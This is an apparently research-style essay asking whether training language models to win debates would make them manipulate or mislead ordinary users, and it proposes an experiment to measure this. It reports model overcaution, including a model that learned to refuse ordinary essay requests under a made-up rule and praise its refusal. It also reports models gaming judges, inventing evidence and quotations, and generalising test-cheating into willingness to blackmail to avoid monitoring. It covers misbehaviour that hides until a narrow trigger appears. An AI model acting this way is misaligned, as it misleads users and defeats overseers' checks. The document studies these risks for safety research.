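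The argument for concern is that no opponent is present when a model talks to a user. A debater might avoid inventing evidence only because an opponent would catch it, and a capable model could notice that this no longer applies with users. Debate training would not directly teach it to make that distinction, because the training never rewards fabrication when no opponent is present, but it would not teach the model to be honest in that situation either.

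Some debates also let a debater make claims that nobody can answer. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic spoke last, so its claims reached the judge unchallenged, as the prosecutor's did. This could matter if the same model later answers users, because the speaking order in training could affect how much practice it gets at making claims that nobody can contradict.

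## Would arguments tuned to a judge also work on users?

In recent debate training the judge has usually been a model, so the persuasive skills a debater learns will work on users only to the extent that people respond to the same arguments. Longer replies with more evidence tend to convince both people and models, and researchers have made models more persuasive to real people by using records of which conversations changed minds. But models also have weaknesses that people don't share, and a debater can win by exploiting them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments without debate, in which researchers told the model to persuade.

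### Do people and models find the same arguments convincing?

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to compare people with eight models. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, told each model to play the poster, and asked it whether each reply had changed its view.

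Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would match the posters 50% of the time. The models matched them 54% to 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

This comparison is a strict test of the models. Another person might also have reacted differently to the same reply, and the researchers did not count a first reply as successful if it took further discussion to persuade the poster. The features associated with success are more informative because they are based on thousands of replies. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature were more likely to persuade.

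| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content that goes beyond the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists and other formatting | 1.06 (just short of significant) | 1.05 |
| Inclusive words such as "we" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Length and links made replies more persuasive to both people and models. But people favored replies that added new material, while models preferred those that stayed close to the poster's own words. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of people and an average of 24% of models, though they made up only 1% of the set.

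Training against a model judge would therefore tend to reward a debater for writing at length and citing sources, which should also help it persuade people. It would tend to reward emotional appeals less. But these findings are correlations in what forum users wrote, and training pushes a model towards whatever works best, which may be something none of them tried.

The models' answers also depended on their instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind in 37.6% of cases when it played the poster, but in only 8.6% as an observer. A debater's win rate with a model judge therefore depends partly on how the developer words the judge's instructions, so it is a poor measure of how well the debater would persuade a person.

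### A trick that fooled several models

Versions of Arnesen and colleagues' debater that won more often with one judge also won more often with another (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). This could mean that the debaters had learned to argue well in general, but tricks that work on one model judge can also work on another.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced such a trick by accident in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, that the much larger gpt-oss-120b gave to answers. Some judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained models to earn high scores from the small judges on general requests, with no opponent, and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

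Most models trained against judges that did not reason reached the top score from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. These models had learned what worked on one judge. Models trained against reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the answers had not really improved. A model built on Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for an essay about the habits that lead to success, it cited a made-up rule against writing essays and praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

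The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judges Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On creative writing, it preferred this eight-billion-parameter model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That ranked the model above several far more capable systems, though it scored only 39% on a set of hard prompts. In a later run with a judge that compared pairs of answers, a model scored 86% on those prompts, again with adversarial answers. Models built on two other base models did less well.

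The small judges had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and presumably some of its weaknesses. High scores from reasoning judges trained without this copying no longer carried over to gpt-oss-120b. But the copying cannot explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, so models from different developers seem to share some weaknesses.

A person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would not be satisfied. Persuading a second model judge is therefore weak evidence that an argument would persuade users. In a debate, an opponent could point out that the rule did not exist, though the judge might ignore this.

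### Practising on a simulated listener

A user can reply to an argument, which a debate judge often cannot do. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on conversations in which a larger model, Qwen3-14B, played the listener. Each listener had a hidden profile. For example, one might resist anything that felt like pressure, and another might see the disputed opinion as part of their identity. The conversations covered healthcare, financial advice, work, education and personal relationships.

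After each reply, the researchers privately asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was being persuasive, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. For each question they subtracted the listener's probability of answering no from its probability of answering yes. The average of the three results, B, lies between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t was

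r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1})/2,

so a reply that moved the listener from −0.2 to 0.4 earned 0.3. The persuader also received a reward at the end, which depended on the listener's decision and on a judge's view of its strategy.

In 120 test conversations, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models that had instructions but no persuasion training. The researchers then changed the listener for 60 of the scenarios. The trained model won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 52% from Qwen3-14B, the listener it had practised on. It beat the untrained persuaders in the comparison with each listener, so it had not merely learned the quirks of Qwen3-14B.

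With only 60 conversations for each listener, these figures could easily be off by about ten points. The listeners also had the same written profiles and rules for deciding when to accept, so much of their behaviour stayed the same even though the model changed. The researchers say it remains an open question whether the results transfer to people.

The model learned a method that could plausibly also work on users. In about 80% of its first turns, it asked an open question about the listener's concerns. It then gave detailed plans and asked for a commitment. Good salespeople do much the same, and the method doesn't depend on the listener being a model. Most debate training would not teach it, because the judge reads the speeches without giving feedback about its concerns.

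### Learning from people who changed their minds

The largest experiment on real people, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. It did not involve debate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the study with several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

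They tested two ways of using earlier conversations to make a model more persuasive. One was to fine-tune open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other was to train a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. Khan and colleagues had used much the same selection method in debates, but their selection model estimated what would convince a judge, while this reward model had learned from people's actual changes of mind.

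Selection raised the open models' effect by 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3. It made a small, eight-billion-parameter Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. For the most capable commercial models, selection added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left the selector less to choose from.

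Neither method closely matches debate training. Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged and only finds persuasive replies that the model could already write. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the model copies past successes and receives no reward for winning. An accidental comparison between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o may be closer. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial learning from text. This is more than the 3.19 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training can therefore greatly change how persuasive a model is to people, and adding debate to it could also have a large effect on them.

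### More claims, and more false ones

The number of checkable claims was the strongest predictor of persuasion. Prompting models to focus on facts and evidence was 27% more effective than simply telling them to be persuasive, and it also beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Selection gave the open models only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the chosen replies were probably better in other ways too.

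Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Selection reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older one's, and it was 62% when researchers told the model to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other prompts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

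The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.51 points and its persuasiveness did not rise. That increase is small, so this is a weak test of whether fabrication works. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's own summary, suggests instead that a model that makes many claims runs out of reliable facts and begins to use weaker ones. If so, a model that learned that more evidence wins could become less truthful without any reward for lying. Rewards for being believed led the Old Bailey prosecutor models to go further and invent evidence.

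### Why debate champions lost

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, and tested why. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared.

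Before that comparison, 43 of the debaters had spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their gain of one percentage point in persuasion could have been due to chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points when it could write freely.

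The debaters also provide a rough human test of whether practice at debating helps in ordinary conversation. They had competed for an average of 8.9 years and moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 7.2 for members of the public who had won a persuasion tournament, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for random members of the public. The debaters beat the tournament winners by only about a point, with overlapping confidence intervals, even though they had been paid to prepare and had chosen the issues they expected to argue best. They were not a random sample of people taught to debate, and models may learn differently, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that years of debating make people unusually persuasive.

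The AI models had no known debate training either. Like any assistant, they already had an advantage in speed and volume, so debate training would add to an already high ability.

### Which debating skills should reach users

Selecting evidence is the skill most likely to carry over to users. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted, and citing more evidence persuades both people and models. Their judge could trust the quotations, but users usually have no such guarantee. Quoting more was honest in training, but it could mislead users if the model kept producing evidence when it had no good evidence left.

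The skill of anticipating objections should also carry over to users. A model that has faced a critic learns which weaknesses an opponent will attack and can address them in its first answer. No experiment has isolated this skill, but two results are consistent with it working on people. In the *Science* study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Conversations let a model respond to a person's particular doubts, though they also contain more text. In the medicine example, a model arguing for the pill could mention the bleeding risk and play it down before the woman thought to ask. This saves her time if the model's answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, it removes the doubt that might have sent her to a doctor.

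Many other winning methods would probably fail with people. A user has no reason to accept an invented rule against essays, and most would ignore the DeepMind critic's quibbles about whether a number could be complex. Impersonating a judge works only if the listener might mistake the model's words for the judge's own, which a user in an ordinary conversation is unlikely to do.

Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words because the judge favoured long critiques, but people seem to share that preference, at least when the extra words contain more claims. The limits may therefore also help users, since a critic that has at most 150 words cannot practise winning by writing more. However, they apply only to the critic, and the same model writes longer answers as the generator.

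Testing a debater on a new judge would catch habits that work only on the original judge. It would not catch habits that exploit weaknesses models share, such as falling for the invented rule, or weaknesses that models and people share, such as favoring longer arguments. To tell these last two kinds of habit apart, developers would have to show the arguments to people.

### Listeners who take advocacy at face value

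How much a debater's skill affects a user depends on whether the user takes into account that the debater chose what to tell them.

Suppose ten studies have tested a supplement, five with favourable results and five with unfavourable ones. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the supplement works, and each unfavourable one halves them, so a reader who starts at 50% confidence and sees all ten stays at 50%. A model arguing for the supplement cites three favourable studies. A reader who treats them as a fair sample multiplies the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and becomes 89% confident. A reader who knows that the model would have found three favourable studies whether or not the supplement worked learns nothing from them and stays at 50%. In a debate, the judge also ends at 50%, because the opponent cites three unfavourable studies.

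Training then teaches the model to find all five favourable studies and its opponent to find all five unfavourable ones. The judge stays at 50%, and so does the reader who allows for the model's selection of evidence. The trusting reader's odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. Better selection has made the model more persuasive only to the trusting reader.

People often fail to make this allowance, even with a warning. Khan and colleagues' human judges knew that a consultant might be defending a wrong answer and still reached the wrong verdict 22% of the time. Users of an assistant have had no such warning, and they can't easily make up for it by spotting individual bad claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things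 up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

The effects of a single conversation fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But participants had only a few of these conversations, while a user may talk to the same assistant every day. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

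## Would a debate-trained model try to persuade users who did not ask?

A model that has learned to win debates could be very persuasive and still treat users fairly if it argues only when asked. Nobody appears to have tested whether debate training makes a model argue unasked more often. In the closest experiment, researchers trained a small model on honest arguments about harmless topics, and it began arguing with users who had not asked it to, most of all about conspiracy theories. Unlike a debater, though, that model was not told to argue during training. Other experiments suggest that such an instruction can stop a habit from spreading, although the habit may return when a later request resembles the training instruction.

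### Counting attempts instead of successes

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built a benchmark for how often models try to persuade. They define an attempt as any content that appears intended to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They count attempts rather than successes because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another, and because researchers cannot ethically try to talk real people into terrorism.

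The benchmark has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control of AI, and plainly harmful proposals such as violence against strangers. For each claim, GPT-4o plays a user whose belief in it is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The user opens by expressing doubt, and the model under test is told to change the user's mind. Another model then judges whether each reply tries to persuade the user.

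Every model Kowal and colleagues tested always tried to persuade the user when the claim was harmless. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of 59 of 100 plainly harmful claims, but it refused every time a user asked for direct help with the acts those claims recommended. Safety training that stops a model from helping with a harmful act may therefore not stop it from recommending that act.

The labels are reasonably reliable, matching the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time. When five models labelled the same set of GPT-4o's conversations about plainly harmful claims, the measured rate of persuasion attempts ranged from 57% to 74%, but was always above half. However, the labelling model did no better than chance at rating the intensity of an attempt on a 100-point scale, so the benchmark counts mild and forceful attempts the same.

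Measures that depend on changing someone's mind have a different problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight automated tests and found that persuasion scores mix how well a model can persuade with how willing it is to try. A debate-trained model might score higher on such a test because it persuades better or only because it refuses less often. Counting attempts comes closer to measuring willingness alone.

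### A model trained on honest arguments

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to persuade from the benchmark. The simulated user still begins by doubting a claim, but the model is not told to defend it, so any attempt to persuade is unprompted. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, before and after training it on persuasive writing.

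Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained only on honest, harmless persuasion would also argue for harmful things. They took their training data from an Anthropic persuasion study, which had collected 1,294 arguments for 56 claims on topics chosen to be nuanced and free of malicious content. They removed the 280 arguments that used deception, leaving 1,014, and used each claim as a user's message and each argument as the model's reply.

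| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | above 91% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The replies also changed in tone and content. When a user said that fresh juice tasted no better than bottled juice, the original model praised the user's thoughtful perspective and mentioned points on both sides. The trained model called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled". In the worst example, a user condemned kidnapping and torturing someone's relative. The original model agreed completely, but the trained model disagreed "respectfully" and suggested that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

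Chang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push it towards a trait without changing its weights. They used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and made one for persuasion from 36 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair attempting persuasion. None reliably increased attempts to persuade. The hallucination vector raised attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, but attempts fell slightly in most other categories. Debate training changes the weights, so it is more like the training that had an effect than like steering.

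For comparison, the researchers trained the model on stereotypically evil replies. Its attempts to persuade users rose to 70% on conspiracy theories and from 0% to 82% on plainly harmful claims. They fell from 91% to 6% on harmless facts, apparently because the model had started encouraging users to believe falsehoods. Training on honest arguments produced about three-quarters of the evil data's increase on conspiracy theories, but only a twentieth of its increase on plainly harmful claims. The model trained on honest arguments therefore looks more like one that has become readier to argue than one that has become malicious.

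### How much the result can bear

Chang and colleagues do not report how much their results would vary between training runs. If each percentage comes from the 100 claims in its category, the increase is more than five standard errors (the typical size of chance variation) on conspiracy theories, about two on harmless opinions, and only slightly more than one on human control. The result for plainly harmful claims rests on four replies. Only the conspiracy result is clearly larger than chance by this rough calculation, which leaves out differences between training runs.

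The benchmark may define persuasion too broadly. Chang and colleagues describe the original model's replies as typically balanced, yet the benchmark counted persuasion attempts on 78% of controversial claims. When a user gives one side of an issue, a reply that mentions the other side may count as an attempt to change their mind. Correcting someone who doubts a well-established fact also counts. Users would welcome some of these replies, so the absolute percentages are a poor measure of how often a model manipulates people.

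The benchmark can also miss persuasion because it counts only attempts to make the user accept the claim. If the trained model sided strongly with a user who opposed a controversial policy, the reply would not count, even if it pushed the user towards a more extreme view. Chang and colleagues note that the trained model often took a firm stance for or against a claim, so the flat result on controversial issues could hide an increase in one-sided answers.

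The similarity between training and testing is a more serious problem. In training, the model saw a short claim and replied with an argument, and in testing it saw a short opinion about a claim. It may have learned to answer opinions with essays, without becoming more likely to persuade someone who asks for a recipe or a contract summary. However, it did more than repeat the training pattern, because its training arguments supported the claim in the user's message, while in testing it often argued against what the user had just said.

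The experiment also has no comparison model trained on neutral writing. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's earlier safety training even when the new data are harmless, which could explain some of the increase on conspiracy theories. A small model may be especially vulnerable to this, and Chang and colleagues tested only one model and one set of arguments.

Simulated users may draw out more persuasion than real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of a Google model's replies to real people about public policy when the model was given only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when it was told to use such cues. Both rates were higher when models played the users. Chang and colleagues also report only first replies, and in Kowal and colleagues' tests, persuasion attempts became rarer as conversations went on.

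Attempts to persuade may not change anyone's mind, since the frequency of cues in the study by Akbulut and colleagues did not consistently predict whether people changed their views. A model that argues unasked would still waste people's time and might mislead some of them, but we can't tell how many from the number of attempts.

The experiment is good evidence that training a model to argue can make it argue unasked in conversations that resemble its training, but weak evidence about how it handles ordinary requests. How far the result applies to debate training depends largely on whether the instructions given to a debater change this behavior.

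### Why the habit might stay in the debate

Chang and colleagues' training examples contained no requests for persuasion, so the model could learn that arguing is the normal response to a person who mentions a claim. In debate training, the prompt identifies the setting as a debate and assigns the model a role, so training might strengthen the model's response to that prompt and leave its other conversations mostly unchanged.

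*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports support for this idea in a different setting. To stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait, the researchers add an instruction asking for that trait to the training data, then remove the instruction after training. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

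The method also reduced emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 sometimes gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated those answers.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, express a similar idea mathematically. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. They assume that training pushes the trait towards a level T* that depends on the reward and not on the prompt. Training the starting model M₀ in context C then has to change the trait by

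T* − T(M₀, C).

As an invented example, suppose training pushes a model to write one-sided replies 90% of the time. Without instructions, the model starts at 20%, so training has to add 70 percentage points. When told to debate, it starts at 86%, so training has to add only 4. If half of the change carries over to ordinary conversations, the share of one-sided replies there rises by 35 points in the first case and 2 in the second. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited a trait more strongly before training were better at containing it.

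Debate prompts should be strong in this sense, because all the models in Kowal and colleagues' study argued for harmless claims whenever they were told to. Debate training can therefore do little to make a model more willing to argue. It may do more to make a model willing to defend falsehoods, since Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they had the wrong answer. An instruction offers less protection if the model resists it. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions often failed to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the model refused.

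The methods a debater learns may also spread more easily than its willingness to argue. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction helped only if it described the trait. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. A prompt to argue against a solution likewise doesn't include instructions to use capital letters, invent quotations or quibble about wording. Even with the "malicious" instruction, the model kept writing insecure code after the researchers removed the instruction. A debate-trained model might therefore rarely argue unasked and still use debaters' methods in its ordinary answers.

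Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples, while debate training usually rewards a model for what it writes itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested inoculation with rewards, using Llama-3.3-70B and coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to do things such as framing a colleague or blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models cheated but were about as willing to do these other things as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in a similar setting, so the result may depend on the models or training details.

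The researchers also used about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach a model, before training, that cheating in training was harmless and even useful. The model agreed when asked and defended the view when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been taught this. A developer who wanted a model to use debate habits only in debates therefore could not rely on teaching it in advance that debate is only a game, or on asking whether it understands this. In these experiments, this kind of instruction worked when it was in the prompt during training.

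### When a request looks like a debate

A habit that seems confined to training may still return. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that looked safe in standard evaluations after inoculation or similar treatment. When they changed the test questions to resemble the training data, the models misbehaved again. Some of the triggers were harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, or even said the opposite. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that the instruction "You write secure code" drew malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code.

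One of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments shows that the trigger can be narrow. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip, so a test that never mentioned fish would have missed the problem.

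Developers would probably combine debate with other kinds of training, as Arnesen and colleagues did when they mixed ordinary instruction examples with debate transcripts. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good examples can leave a problem in place but hidden until a trigger appears. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation did not remove it. However, misbehaviour was usually less common when the models learned from text they had written themselves, or when the training examples included reasoning. In debate training with rewards, models normally learn from their own text, and often that text includes reasoning, so the resulting habits might be less likely to return than those in the worst experiments.

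Some ordinary requests resemble a debate. Asking which of two phones to buy gives the model two competing answers, and asking it to check a piece of work is even closer to what a critic sees. Suppose a student pastes in a correct proof and asks whether it is right. If the DeepMind critic's habit of objecting to sound solutions carried over, the model might tell her that a sound step needed more justification, and she might give up the proof. She asked for an assessment, so she would have little reason to suspect that the model was arguing a case.

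This example is speculative, but researchers could look for such triggers before users encounter them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's internal activations on new prompts with its activations on the inoculation prompt. The more similar they were, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording did. The same comparison in a debate-trained model might show which everyday requests are, to the model, most like the critic's prompt.

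### One set of weights for the critic and the assistant

In the post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that a deployed model would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic's reply and everything after it. The critic exists to make the training signal accurate, so they mostly do not mind how it behaves as long as the generator's first answer is correct and aligned. They write that the critic may lie and that debate would still be working correctly. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

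The reasoning works for the critic's words, since users never see them, but it does not cover what the model learns by writing them. The generator and the critic share weights in Kenton and colleagues' setup, so discarding the critic's replies at deployment does not undo their effect on the model. The comparison with a defence attorney is also generous to the critic, because lawyers may argue for a guilty client but may not invent evidence, and the critic invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge.

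The post's main argument for debate makes this gap more important. Kenton and colleagues worry that frequent supervision mistakes, such as rewarding a coding agent for tampering with its tests, might teach the model to act as if the ends justify the means. A critic that wins by inventing a quotation is also rewarded for misbehaving. If rewarded misbehaviour can spread from coding to other tasks, it could plausibly spread from the critic's role to other roles.

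Within the debate, the critic ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt told it to attack the solution or to confirm correct ones. This weakens a possible defense of the design, that attacking a solution is the critic's assigned job while tampering with tests goes against what the user wanted.

The inoculation experiments suggest that the two prompts could have different effects outside the debate. With the adversarial prompt, the model does roughly what it is told, so training may change it less. With the honest prompt, it learns to find fault with correct work despite being told not to, which could teach it that instructions to be fair do not matter much. That would be a worse lesson for an assistant, so the honest prompt might be the riskier one to train with, even though it sounds more ethical. Nobody has tested this, and even the adversarial prompt does not instruct the critic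 to make things up.

The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence that roles can stay separate. When trained with a critic, the generator avoided the hacking habits it developed without one, even while the critic was learning tricks. The same weights were used for both roles, so the prompts seem to have kept at least some habits apart. But the generator had its own reward for solving problems, and the judge and the critic examined every solution. The training had no such reward for ordinary conversations, so the generator's behaviour is weak evidence about how the model would treat a user asking for advice.

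Developers could keep the critic's habits out of the released model by training the critic separately and releasing only the generator. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory needed, but might stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning. The released model would have no practice at attacking other people's work, but it would keep the persuasive habits it learned from writing answers to convince a judge.

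## What experiment would measure the carry-over directly?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model to debate and then measured how it treats ordinary users. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to debate. Akbulut and colleagues, also there, measured how Gemini 3 Pro influences people, but not how debate training changes that influence. An experiment combining the two would train models that differ only in how they are rewarded, then test each one as an ordinary assistant.

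### Four versions of one model

Researchers would make four versions of one model. They would reward one for winning debates, another for winning consultancies before the same judge, and a third for giving answers that match an answer key. The fourth would get no further training.

Comparing the debate version with the untrained one would show every change, including those that any long reinforcement learning run might cause. The version trained on the answer key helps to separate out these general effects, because it also learned from rewards but didn't have to convince anyone. Comparing the debate version with the consultancy version would show the effect of having an opponent. Developers would probably care most about that comparison, since training against a judge alone is the usual alternative to debate.

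Kenton and colleagues have trained three such versions from one starting model, though their version without an opponent chose its own answers, as in open consultancy. If they still have the weights, testing those models on ordinary requests would be an easy first step. But finding no carry-over would be weak evidence, because the models argued only about mathematics. The full experiment should also train on questions about documents, where a debater can win by selecting and quoting evidence. The QuALITY questions would work, since they come with an answer key.

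The experiment also needs to match the amount of training across versions. Kenton and colleagues' debate model learned more slowly than the version without a critic, so after the same number of steps, debate could look safe only because the model had changed less. Researchers should therefore test every version at several points in training and compare them at equal accuracy as well as at equal numbers of steps.

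The debate and consultancy versions would each have two forms. In one, the model would defend an assigned answer, which would be wrong half the time, and in the other it would choose its own. If models became less honest with users only when trained to defend assigned answers, developers could avoid the problem by letting debaters choose, as Irving and colleagues intended.

The generator and critic would share weights in some debate versions but not in others. With separate weights, researchers could also test the critic as an assistant, though no developer would release it. If the critic told users that sound work was faulty and the generator did not, the habit would come from the critic's role, and testing the shared version would measure how much of the habit reaches users. The experiment would use eight models: four trained in debates, two in consultancies, one on the answer key, and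 the untrained one.

### Measures for an ordinary conversation

The test prompts would not mention a debate, a judge or a side to defend. To measure unprompted attempts to persuade, researchers could use Chang and colleagues' version of the benchmark that Kowal and colleagues built, which removes the instruction to persuade. They would need to extend it to count attempts to push users away from a claim as well as towards it, and to include requests that contain no opinion, such as asking for a recipe or a contract summary. An untrained model should almost never argue in reply to those requests, so even a small increase after debate training would be noticeable. Some requests should also resemble the critic's work, such as checking a proof.

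Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change by having participants rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging at least five messages with the model. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead. Participants then made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the finance study, for example, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health study, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

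Both groups that talked to the model in that evaluation met one with a covert goal, so the evaluation would need another group whose model has no goal. This complicates the scoring, because Akbulut and colleagues counted movement towards the model's goal. A model without a goal might push half of its users up by ten points and the other half down by ten, and the average change would be zero. Researchers could instead measure how far people move in either direction, or whether they end up better informed. The fictitious supplements suit the second measure, because the researchers know every fact about them. One brings sleep quickly but raises the risk of grogginess the next morning, so researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they knew about this risk. Testing a model with a covert goal would still be useful for measuring persuasive ability.

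Akbulut and colleagues also counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. None of the eight covers omitting a drawback or quoting selectively, which are among the methods a debater is most likely to learn. They also checked their labelling model's accuracy only on conversations about public policy. The experiment would therefore need other measures alongside the cue count.

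Invented claims are easiest to count when the model works from a fixed record. In most persuasion benchmarks, a model may cite any fact, and researchers cannot easily tell which ones it made up. Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving the prosecutor a numbered list of evidence. When a model answers ordinary users, the record could be a tenancy agreement or a medicine leaflet, and any detail the document does not support would count as invented.

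Wei and colleagues used a model to find the inventions. That is risky here because some of the versions were trained to convince a model judge and might persuade the labeller too. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) uses a rule-based program, which cannot be persuaded. In the paper's sales task, a scripted buyer asks five fixed questions about a product, and the program compares each answer with the product's specification and marks it accurate, misleading or false. The score is the share of answers that are misleading or false. Researchers could keep the questions and the program, but would have to drop the instruction that casts the model as a seller.

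### Counting what a model leaves out

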